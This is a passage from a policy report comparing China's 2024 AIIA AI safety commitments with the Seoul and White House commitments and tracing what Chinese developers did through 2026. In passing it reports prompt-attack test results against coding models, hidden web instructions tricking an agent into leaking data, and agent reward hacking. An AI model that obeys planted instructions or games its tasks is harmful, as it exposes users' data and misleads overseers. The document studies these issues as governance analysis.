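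The commitments fit the catch-up era better than the plenum clause does. A government that wants its companies to catch up has good reason to prefer promises to laws, and to prefer promises that wouldn't stop anyone from building a model. The plenum clause, by contrast, had the Central Committee calling for a new oversight system during a period of loosening. But Singer and Sheehan note that months passed without clear signs of a government-connected safety institution. Because the clause was vague and had no immediate consequences, it contradicts their account only slightly.

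AIIA's earlier record also follows their pattern. It drew up its pledge on recommendation algorithms at the end of the permissive first era, and CAC issued the binding rules during the crackdown. If the same thing happened again, the 2024 promises would become binding rules once the leadership felt confident enough to impose them. Signing in December 2024 would then be a sensible precaution even for a company that expected no new rules for several years. But two rounds of pledges are too few to establish a cycle, and the rules on algorithms began with a dispute over news content that had no real counterpart in 2024.

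The cycles explain the climate in which AIIA worked, and help to account for the voluntary form of the commitments and for what AIIA left out. They cannot explain why the companies signed in December rather than six months earlier, since all of 2024 belongs to the same era. They also do not show whether CAICT was prompted by the Central Committee or by Seoul, because a relaxed leadership would have tolerated a pledge with either origin.

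### The evidence that would settle it

The most useful single fact would be the date of the first draft of the commitments. If it was written before the plenum met on 15 July, supporters of the directive explanation would have to show that CAICT had heard about the clause from the draft decision that circulated in May. If it was written before the Seoul organisers contacted Chinese companies, that would rule out Seoul as the starting point. The date of that contact matters more than the summit date because companies and their advisers may have seen the proposed text weeks before 21 May.

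An internal task list, of the kind the plenum decision asked departments to draw up, could provide stronger evidence of a directive. If MIIT listed a company pledge under the AI safety clause and made CAICT responsible for it, that would largely prove the directive explanation. A list that assigned the pledge to CAICT under a heading such as international cooperation or preparation for the Paris summit would be evidence against it.

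Successive drafts of the commitments would show which texts the drafters worked from and what they removed. For example, an early draft might contain thresholds like those in the Seoul text, and a later one might not. If a note showed that MIIT had asked for the deletion, that would indicate that the ministry controlled the content, even if the commitments were based on a foreign text. If Alibaba or Tencent had asked for it, the companies were bargaining, and the commitments would look less like an instruction from above.

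CAICT's invitations to companies would show what it thought would persuade them. It might have cited the plenum, the coming summit, future standards or the names of competitors that had already agreed. Interviewers should also ask Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest whether they received an invitation, and ask the companies that stayed away from Seoul what they told the organisers in May. An answer such as "we were waiting for guidance from Beijing" would strongly support the view that the plenum made it politically safe for companies to commit, especially if backed by an email from the time.

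Recollections alone would be less reliable. A Chinese official has good reason to say that the work implemented a Central Committee decision, regardless of what prompted the work, and someone who helped organise the Seoul commitments has just as much reason to see the influence of those commitments in Beijing.

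## What the commitments say, set beside the Party texts and the Seoul text

Without early drafts or correspondence, the finished texts are the best evidence of which documents AIIA's drafters consulted. AIIA released its commitments in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ in a few places that affect the comparison. The security news site Secrss (2025) reprinted the July 2025 revision in both languages. The revision barely changed the English text of the first five commitments, so their Chinese wording is probably the same as in December 2024.

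### The six promises

The first promise is mostly about organisation. Each company is to name a leader responsible for AI safety, form a specialist team to assess risks, and manage risk from development through to deployment. It is also to take suitable safety measures when it releases open-source models, and to set what the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) calls "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese for "realistic" (符合实际需求) is closer to "suited to actual needs", and AIIA left each company to decide what it needs. AIIA also did not define "baseline". In its December 2024 report, CAICT used the same Chinese term for "baseline" to describe a Singaporean programme that helps developers test their models against a reference level. If AIIA meant the same thing, a baseline is a level to measure a model against, but AIIA did not specify what a company must do when a model falls short.

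Under the second promise, specialists red-team a model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where the companies hope to sell. One of the promise's aims is better performance, and it does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their testers. Singer describes both sets of commitments as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats", which is accurate for the Seoul text but overstates the Chinese one.

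Under the third promise, companies are to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful material in the training data. They are also to encrypt the data they handle in their business, restrict access to trade secrets, private information and files that users upload, and keep models from revealing any of it without permission. Under the fourth, they are to monitor the hardware and software on which the models run, simulate break-ins regularly, and have a plan for incidents that covers who is accountable and how to improve afterwards. Both promises resemble the assurances a corporate customer would want before connecting a chatbot to its own files.

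The fifth promise is to publish safety measures, describe what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, and warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. The sixth is to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots, share the findings, and build AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the closest AIIA came to mentioning loss of control, and AIIA asked companies to study these elements but not to guard against them.

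### What the Seoul signatories promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) have two layers. In the opening, the companies affirm eight existing good practices:

- red-teaming by insiders and outsiders
- sharing information
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
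- helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- reporting what models can and cannot do
- studying risks to society
- using advanced AI on the world's greatest challenges

The second layer is a procedure for severe risks. It applies only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A company assesses the risks before it deploys a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and gives concrete examples. Home governments may have a say in setting the thresholds. The company monitors how close the model comes to them, and continues to develop and deploy it only if the remaining risk would stay below them. If nothing can reduce the risk enough, the company does not develop or deploy the model.

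The signatories also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work, publish how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders played in assessing risks. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

The opening list of the Seoul text covers the same eight subjects, in the same order and often in the same words, as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which American companies had accepted earlier. If AIIA's text resembles this list, it therefore also resembles the American text. Only the procedure built on thresholds is distinctive to the Seoul text.

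### The comparison, clause by clause

In the table, "Party texts" means the plenum decision, the official study guide to it, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

| AIIA's text | Nearest Seoul passage | Nearest Party passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: unpredictable risks; safety that supports high-quality development | None | Xi's initiative on risks that are hard to foresee; the plenum decision on development and security | Seoul: no counterpart. Party: close wording |
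| I. Safety leader, team and risk management | Assess risks across a model's life; assign roles and resources | Xi's initiative on preventing risks, with nothing on how companies organise | Seoul: same idea. Party: no counterpart |
| I. Risk baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk | None | Seoul: same idea in part, without the consequences. Party: no counterpart |
| I. Safety measures for open source | None | None | No counterpart in either |
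| II. Testing and red-teaming | Red-teaming; risk assessment before deployment | Xi's initiative on testing according to level of risk | Same idea in both |
| III. Data security | None on training data or users' files | Xi's initiative on privacy and data security | Seoul: no counterpart. Party: same idea |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Cybersecurity for unreleased weights; reports of flaws from outsiders | The plenum decision on strengthening cybersecurity | Same idea in both, but very general in the Party text |
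| V. Transparency | Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | None on disclosure by companies | Seoul: close wording. Party: no counterpart |
| VI. Safety research | Research on risks to society | Xi's initiative on avoiding bias and discrimination | Same idea in both |
| VI. AI for society's challenges | AI for the world's greatest challenges | Xi's initiative on AI for good | Seoul: close wording. Party: same idea |

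The plenum clause on AI is not in the table because it contains nothing that a company could promise. Its official translation and the English version of the companies' commitments both use the word "oversight", but the Chinese words differ. The companies accept the "oversight of all stakeholders", where the Chinese word is 监督 (*jiandu*), here meaning scrutiny by society at large. The plenum clause uses *jianguan*.

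The English also refers to a wider audience. AIIA wrote there that self-discipline was key to the trust of the global community, while the Chinese, at least in the July 2025 version, mentions only the trust of society (社会信任). AIIA seems to have adapted the English for foreigners, so the reference to the global community is weaker evidence than it looks that the commitments themselves were for an international audience.

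Party language is concentrated in the preamble. The warning about unpredictable risks nearly repeats a line from Xi's initiative, which CAICT quoted in its report that month. AIIA's preamble also pairs high-quality development with high-level security, as the plenum decision does at the start of its part on national security, though officials use that pairing on many other subjects. The phrase "secure/safe and controllable" is missing, although it is close to the leaders' own formula and appeared in the draft pledge in New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). An alliance eager to show that it was carrying out the leadership's wishes would have had good reason to use the phrase again.

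The closest domestic counterparts to the promises come from state bodies. In its September 2024 framework, TC260 warned of data poisoning, asked for emergency plans, and advised service providers to publish the capabilities and limitations of their products. It also advised them to explain proper use in contracts or service agreements. AIIA's fifth promise is the one that most resembles Seoul's, but it mentions service agreements, which neither the Seoul text nor the American one does. That detail probably came from a Chinese source.

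CAICT's report is closer still to the commitments. It recommends a specialist risk team under a senior leader, red-team attacks, checks for poisoned data, encryption, and emergency plans for damaged hardware. It names agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) as the fields where safety work is struggling to keep up, and AIIA uses the same two examples in its research promise. The openings of both texts also share a slightly odd expression about technology releasing "value dividends" (价值红利). This suggests that the same office, or people who worked closely together, wrote both documents. They came out in the same month, so we cannot tell from the resemblance which came first.

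### Singer's argument from wording

A month after the companies signed, Singer claimed that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. He noted that both texts present themselves as industry self-regulation and cover red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, internal organisation, research on risks, and the use of AI for global challenges. He found their language sometimes "identical". AI Frontiers also found that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. Concordia AI was more reserved, seeing similarities on transparency and basic safety research but more emphasis on critical thresholds in the Seoul text.

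He argues that an idea in Chinese policy lasts longer if people can trace it to Chinese roots, and he sees a pattern of foreign ideas being restated in "Party-speak". This pattern would also explain why AIIA did not acknowledge a foreign model.

The English texts share terms such as red-teaming and a few short phrases, but no full sentence, so "identical" is a strong word for them. The Chinese is a little closer in one place, the fifth promise, where companies "publicly disclose" (公开披露) a model's functions, fields of use and limitations. That wording matches the Seoul promise to report them publicly better than AIIA's own English does.

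Ordinary safety practice could account for much of this overlap. By late 2024 the G7 and the Canadian government had their own voluntary codes, and CAICT's report describes American and international standards for managing AI risk throughout a system's life. A competent drafter who had never seen the Seoul text would still have included a safety team, testing before release and a statement of a model's limits, so the presence of these measures is weak evidence of borrowing. Unusual details shared by the texts would be stronger evidence.

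The end of AIIA's last promise is the best candidate for such a peculiarity. The White House and Seoul lists both end with a promise to study risks to society, followed by a promise to build useful AI, which a safety pledge does not need. AIIA ends with the same two subjects in the same order, and common practice alone is unlikely to have produced that arrangement. AIIA also added "AI for good", a principle from Xi's initiative, to the promise about society's challenges. This is a small example of the pattern Singer describes, in which a foreign idea is expressed in Party language. A domestic origin could explain the sentence, since a drafter starting from "AI for good" might naturally mention benefits to society, but it would not explain why the sentence follows the one on risk research.

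This makes borrowing from abroad quite likely, but the source may not have been Seoul. AIIA's wording is slightly closer to the White House text, which mentions bias and discrimination in its research promise and refers to the greatest challenges of "society". The Seoul signatories promised research on societal risks without mentioning bias, and wrote of the "world's" challenges. The differences are small. A translator could have caused one of them, and TC260 had also listed bias and discrimination among the risks of AI. Still, the differences mean that the shared wording is not enough to identify Seoul as the source. The Seoul text was probably more familiar in Beijing, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

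Singer's argument is therefore stronger for the general form of the commitments than for their supposed borrowing from the Seoul text. AIIA used little from the part of that text that was new in May 2024. The clearest overlap with that part is the duty to assign people and resources to safety, which is generic enough that AIIA might have included it anyway.

### What AIIA left out

The missing thresholds cannot have been an oversight. The UK government put the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model near the top of its announcement and pointed out that a Chinese company had accepted it. CAICT knew of both the thresholds and the promise, as its December report shows.

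CAICT gave companies similar advice. Its report recommends that they consider delaying or cancelling deployment when a high-priority risk has a large effect on a particular use and cannot soon be reduced. This is much milder than the Seoul promise, because it concerns a system's use and not its development, and a company weighs costs against benefits before deciding. The company also sets its own standard of acceptable risk, which CAICT expects to change with the law, social ethics and the level of economic development. Under the Seoul procedure, a company has to explain its threshold in advance, and it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed that threshold.

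The July 2025 revision of the commitments, made three months after Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks, still set no thresholds. According to the text in Secrss, it added a seventh promise on international cooperation and rewrote the sixth to cover misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The rewrite strengthened the language on misuse but removed the reference to uncontrollable elements, which had been the only wording close to loss of control.

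AIIA's text also omits several less prominent Seoul promises. It does not require companies to publish a safety framework, share information about dangers with one another, reward outsiders for finding flaws, protect unreleased weights from insiders, or label AI-generated content. The Seoul signatories were to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by governments, where appropriate, whereas AIIA asked for specialist testers but did not say whether they could all be employees. This is a little surprising, since CAICT tests models professionally and could have included a role for itself.

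### Domestic reasons for the differences

Existing Chinese rules explain some of these omissions fairly well. China's deepfake regulation already required labels on some AI-generated content, and TC260 wanted further standards, so a voluntary promise to label content would have added little. Companies already had to register public chatbots with the authorities and submit to tests, which reduced the need for a promise to share information with the government. The rules do not explain why AIIA omitted information sharing between companies, which would have been useful in a country with so many developers.

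Open-source releases help to explain why the AIIA commitments do not mention protecting model weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and theft is a smaller worry when anyone can download them. These releases are also why AIIA needed a line on open source. The Seoul text has no such line, although its signatories included Meta and Mistral, which also released open models. CAICT observed that a government could easily write rules for open-source models but would struggle to enforce them once the models circulated around the world.

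The line had little official precedent. In 2024 TC260 mainly treated open source as something to promote. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about abuse in TC260's second edition, which came nine months after AIIA had raised the subject, though AIIA asked only for "appropriate" measures.

The absence of thresholds is harder to explain. Singer suggests that they looked too restrictive, partly because the Chinese government wanted growth, which the Carnegie Endowment also called the leaders' immediate priority in 2025. But Britain and South Korea also wanted growth, and their governments announced a text that included thresholds. Singer also cites the lasting effects of the earlier crackdown on technology companies, which are particular to China.

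Other explanations are more practical. A company cannot credibly promise to stop at a threshold it cannot measure, and Chinese evaluators had done little work on deception or on help with building weapons before mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers. The signatories also included a telephone operator and makers of face-recognition software, which would have had little use for a procedure designed for the most advanced general-purpose models. Home governments were supposed to advise on the Seoul thresholds where appropriate, but it was unclear which Chinese agency would do so, and a ministry might not have wanted to be asked publicly to decide when a national champion should stop work.

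Domestic conditions offer a simpler explanation for the promises on data and infrastructure. Chinese law already required companies to protect personal data, and business customers wanted to know that their secrets were safe. Singer notes that the Chinese text covers data and infrastructure more comprehensively than the Seoul text. Xi's initiative also mentions data security, but companies would have needed these protections even if he had never spoken about AI.

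Domestic conditions therefore explain what AIIA added and left out better than they explain what it shared with foreign texts. Only some of those conditions are political. The wish for growth came from the leadership, but customers' worries, existing laws and the state of testing would have influenced the text under almost any leadership. An omission is also easy to explain in hindsight, because it nearly always served some interest.

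### Whether the two texts mean the same by safety

Singer concluded from the resemblance that leading developers in both countries had reached "a surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, objects that the shared words hide different ideas, because the Party-state's first concern is political control.

Colville's main evidence is the national standard for generative AI, to which ten of the seventeen signatories contributed. Regulators had been preparing it since at least February 2024, so the companies knew of it when they signed. The red-teaming it requires uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions that developers update every month. Its list of 31 main risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity and social stability. A company could therefore do thorough, good-faith red-teaming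 that tests whether a model will say something politically disloyal.

He also asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all signatories, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's suggested some, but added official initiatives and a reminder about national unity. One of Zhipu's models denied that Taiwan had ever gone through democratisation, though Zhipu had gone furthest in promising to manage extreme risks. Three chatbots are a small sample, but their answers show that a company can make international safety promises and also filter its models' answers politically.

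Some of CAICT's work supports the objection. According to its report, the content part of its safety benchmark covers "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线), information leaks, and social ethics. A red line in a Chinese content test is output that a model must not produce, whereas the Seoul debate uses the term for a level of danger at which a developer should stop.

The best reply is that the standard and the commitments serve different purposes. Companies must satisfy CAC's rules on political content before they can offer a chatbot to the public, so they did not need a voluntary text from MIIT's side to make them comply. The AIIA commitments mention neither socialist values nor national unity, and most of them concern problems such as stolen data, broken infrastructure and unreliable advice in medicine or finance. The standard also covers more than political content. CSET's *Cybersecurity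 Technology*, an English translation of it, notes that the final version adds much detail on preventing the use of personal information and copyrighted work in training data without permission.

Chinese institutions also used *anquan* for matters other than politics. An interview that the China Media Project itself published after the plenum gives Sheehan's reading of the AI clause, that it concerns public safety and not content. CAICT's report lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among dangers to all humanity, and the American frameworks to which it referred the signatories also cover such dangers. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

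The history of the standard partly supports each side. It grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. According to Ng, that document advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification, and for misuse in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. So the officials who wrote about political content were also thinking about extreme risks. But they set no concrete tests for those risks, and the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify them. The more formal text kept the political questions, roughly as Colville would have predicted.

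His objection weakens Singer's hope of consensus more than it weakens Singer's claim about origins. Drafters can take a phrase from a foreign document and give it a narrower or more political meaning, and "Party-speak" would make that easier. If they did, the outline of the commitments could come from the White House and Seoul, but foreigners could learn little from them about which dangers Chinese companies would look for. The datasets that CAICT asked the signatories to describe would be better evidence of that than the wording of the commitments.

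## What companies did after signing, 2025 to 2026

CAICT had asked the seventeen signatories to report on their safety work by 15 March 2025, and how they responded is a second test of why they signed. Companies that took the commitments as an instruction from the leadership should have reported fully and done more each time Xi spoke more strongly about safety, whereas those that signed to oblige CAICT or to reassure foreign customers could stop once CAICT or the customers were satisfied.

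### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT and AIIA published the results in July 2025 on a website they launched around the time of WAIC. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 typical practices in areas such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a summary of that year's WAIC, found the entries "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies.

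CAICT published 43 practices from 18 companies, an average of fewer than two and a half per company, compared with the six promises each had made. It may have published only a selection. The list of signatories had grown to 22, so at least four of them seem to have disclosed nothing, but CAICT's account does not name the 18 that did. The five new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The start-ups Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest, which were not on the first list, were not on the new one either.

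CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance gives more concrete examples of company practice. China Mobile had issued internal guidelines on AI risks, Tencent had built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek was auditing the code of its training platform. These practices fit the promises on risk management and infrastructure, but business customers would want them too. CAICT cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to show how a company should set its bottom lines. For the most advanced risks, it uses OpenAI as its example of a company that has decided how much danger to accept.

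Nobody seems to have checked the disclosures systematically. CAICT suggested that future testing could establish whether they were true and whether the measures worked. CAICT had tested some of the signatories' products. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes its results, published in November 2025, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai). CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks. All three companies had promised to red-team their models before release. Some of the models may be older than the promise, but the results give little reason to think the promise had changed much.

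CAICT had set a March deadline for the reports, so Xi's April 2025 speech cannot have started the reporting exercise. The speech may have made companies more willing to publish, though the choice of WAIC as the venue suggests a foreign audience. According to CAICT's announcement, reprinted by Secrss, international participants at WAIC highly appreciated the companies' voluntary efforts.

CAICT also states in the January 2026 report that it researched and drafted the December 2024 commitments itself, working through AIIA. The text therefore came from a ministry's think tank, and the companies' part in writing it remains unclear. CAICT does not say whether the ministry had asked for it.

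### Did DeepSeek miss a second round?

In October 2025, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", referring to the revised version released under CnAISDA's name at WAIC in July. A reader commented under the article that the revised version was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

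No company's name appears under the July text, which Secrss reprints in full in both languages. According to its opening, the commitments are being launched by the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutions. Its presenters included representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second research body under MIIT. Alibaba's and Tencent's names are missing as well as DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it had withdrawn or refused.

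"Work plan" is a poor description of the document, which consists of seven promises about what companies will do, one more than before. The plan is in CAICT's accompanying announcement, which says CAICT will work with the "signatory companies" to put the new text into practice through disclosure and testing. CAICT seems to have assumed that companies that had signed six promises would accept seven. In January 2026 it still counted its 22 signatories under the original commitments and described the July text separately, as a consensus on governance.

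The reader's other claim is that DeepSeek was among the companies that reported. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because CAICT gives only the number of companies. The July revision is therefore good evidence of what CAICT and its partners wanted from companies in 2025, but not of what the companies had agreed to.

### Promises about agents

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA's next pledge, a set of safety commitments for AI agents, in early February 2026. It doesn't give the clauses or the companies' names. The number of signatories was down from 17 in December 2024, which could mean that companies were less enthusiastic or that fewer of them were selling agents.

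At about the same time, on 3 February, AIIA held its 16th plenary meeting in Beijing. According to SESEC's summary of the speeches, *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director-general at MIIT, set out four priorities, the last of which included new security tools and stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT also put self-discipline last, in a list of five. Gan's call for self-regulation is closer to a request from the ministry than anything known about the 2024 commitments, but most of his speech was about chips, industrial models and getting AI into factories. SESEC mentions no agent pledge among the meeting's results, and the one new initiative it describes was about energy and the environment.

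Most of China's public scare about AI agents that winter came after the companies had signed, so it probably does not explain their commitments. The scare concerned OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines or in the cloud, which had spread quickly. MIIT published a warning about some versions in its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. AIIA had worked on industry standards for agents before OpenClaw became popular, but the scare influenced its next steps, which were to collect good practices from cloud providers and run security tests.

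In July 2026 a different body, the China Internet Association, released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud arm among the 31 first signatories. The report appeared four days before Xi's speech at WAIC, so the speech did not prompt the pact. Companies have a commercial reason to sign, because an agent is useful only if people give it access to their messages, files and accounts, and few will do so if they expect it to leak their data.

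### Few of the leaders' new words

In April 2025 Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The signatories had already promised in December 2024 to monitor the hardware and software their models run on and to prepare for emergencies. The July 2025 revision did not add early warning or mention loss of control.

It did add the language of Chinese diplomacy. The seventh promise commits companies to international dialogue on safety, public education and training that helps close the gap between countries and people with AI and those without. At the same conference, China's vice foreign minister spoke about bridging that gap, and Premier Li Qiang offered help to developing countries. If the drafters were following the leadership, they seem to have drawn more on its statements to foreigners about sharing AI than on Xi's earlier remarks to the Politburo about emergencies.

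Yu Xiaohui, whose institution led the work on the revision, knew about the extreme risks it omits. At the session that released it, he warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revised text refers only to misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Yu also called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword", a year before Xi used the same expression.

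CAICT's later work partly explains this. In November 2025 it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but was unlikely soon, though it still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also said that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

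Less than three months later, CAICT included loss of control in a new version of its safety benchmark, along with deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. AIIA presented the benchmark at its February plenary, a few days after the Politburo session where Yu lectured and Xi listed loss of control of technology among new risks. A few days is too short to redesign a large set of tests, though Yu may well have heard the remark. The change also came five months before Xi used the phrase about AI in particular. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and that the first results were about agents running on personal devices.

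### After the Western turn

Western governments became less interested in AI safety during 2025, or at least used the term less. CAICT noted the change and gave three examples: France called its February summit an "action" summit instead of a "safety" one, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. President Trump had ordered a review of earlier AI policies in January.

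Chinese companies nevertheless kept signing commitments. Five joined the AIIA commitments after the Paris summit, 13 signed the agent commitments a year later, and 31 signed the data pact in July 2026. This counts against the idea that they were merely following Western governments.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that Chinese companies were imitating Western ones, which continued the practice. By CAICT's count, the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that five American companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Four of the five had also weakened or voided their promises to pause on their own if they neared a dangerous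 level of capability. In 2026, Chinese companies could therefore still find plenty of safety documents abroad to copy, but they faced less pressure from foreign example to promise a pause.

The topics of the Chinese pledges also changed in much the same direction as Western policy. CAICT described a worldwide shift in focus from broad risks to the specific problems that prevent industry from using AI, which it saw as progress towards a more practical stage of governance. A pact on how agents handle personal data is an example of this more practical approach.

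AIIA also had its own reasons to continue. It produced documents routinely and hardly needed a foreign summit or a speech by Xi to prompt another pledge. According to SESEC, it had 1,439 members and 45 working groups by early 2026, and in the previous year it had held 223 events and published 58 technical specifications.

### Registration

The state's requirements for Chinese developers are stricter than those in any of these texts. Before a company can launch a generative AI service for the public, it must complete a safety assessment and register the service with the authorities. It must also label the model's output with both visible marks and hidden ones that software can detect. CAC follows up with enforcement campaigns, including two in 2025 on AI misuse and on platforms' algorithms.

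The assessment largely determines what safety work a company has to do first, including testing its model on the political questions that the national standard requires. A company cannot legally offer its service to the Chinese public if the model fails, but it faces no comparable penalty for filing a vague report with AIIA or not filing one. A manager with a fixed testing budget would naturally spend it on passing the assessment.

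This system has not prevented Chinese developers from building powerful models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert assessments for the Asia Society, Kristy Loke describes how the government paired the 2023 rules on generative AI with a message that regulators should regulate lightly, issuing prompt, narrow prohibitions without discouraging good-faith innovation. DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, three of the strongest Chinese models of their time, all appeared under these rules. So the state has been fairly relaxed about how capable models become, even though it strictly controls what public chatbots may say.

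China also lacks an obvious body to examine models' capabilities. Paul Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, but he found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds large models, so having it evaluate its competitors would be awkward.

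Registration began before the plenum, the Seoul summit and Xi's speeches on risk, so it explains why companies had safety staff and test procedures to report in 2025, regardless of what the leadership had said since.

### What developers told visitors in Shanghai

At WAIC in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow of the Asia Society's policy institute, spoke to people from Chinese laboratories and others close to the regulators. He concluded that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority. Developers followed government rules and already found them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice safety meant security and control of information. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities".

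Graylin does not name the people he spoke to or say how many there were, so his account is a well-placed visitor's impression rather than a survey. Several of them argued that American chip controls made AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument.

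Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He saw "major evolution in thinking" since 2025, and reported that a leading safety researcher had joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But his best examples are research institutions: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built tools to test models and agents throughout their development, and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, which was studying catastrophic risks. Graylin agrees that some safety institutes were paying more attention to loss of control. The two accounts could both be right if the institutes have made progress on safety that the companies have not yet made.

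Xi had only just made his remark on loss of control when the interviews took place, so they cannot show what the companies thought of it. But fifteen months after he had warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks, the people Graylin met still described safety as something the regulator required.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index supports much of what Graylin heard. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the grades for the three Chinese companies in the index and for Anthropic, which ranked first.

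| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's mark was unchanged. xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and Mistral came last.

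All three Chinese companies did best on current harms, which include privacy, watermarks and standard safety tests. Chinese rules already cover personal data and the labelling of AI content. The companies did badly on risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders examine its models before release. None of the three had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute writes that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". It called leaving safety entirely to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

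The index is based on the Future of Life Institute's own concerns, so a company could keep every promise in AIIA's text and still score poorly. Scores also depend partly on disclosure. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed as having done so. DeepSeek may be doing more than its F suggests. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered its efforts to stop agents from reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. Safety researchers care about this problem, but so do companies that sell agents, because customers will not pay for agents that don't do the task properly.

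Z.ai's lack of a safety framework is more awkward because the company, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one before the Paris summit of February 2025. AI Frontiers had already reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, appears to take the risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that he signed that month's public statement on the dangers of superintelligence, which no corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed. His concern was evidently not enough to get a framework written when neither the Chinese state nor AIIA required one.

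### New caution in autumn 2026

Three Chinese developers took visible safety steps in the months after Xi's speech at WAIC. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 10 September, a new safety department at ByteDance on 15 October, and limits on the cyberattack abilities of Moonshot's Kimi on 29 October. The timing fits the view that companies respond to the top leader, but other pressures were growing too.

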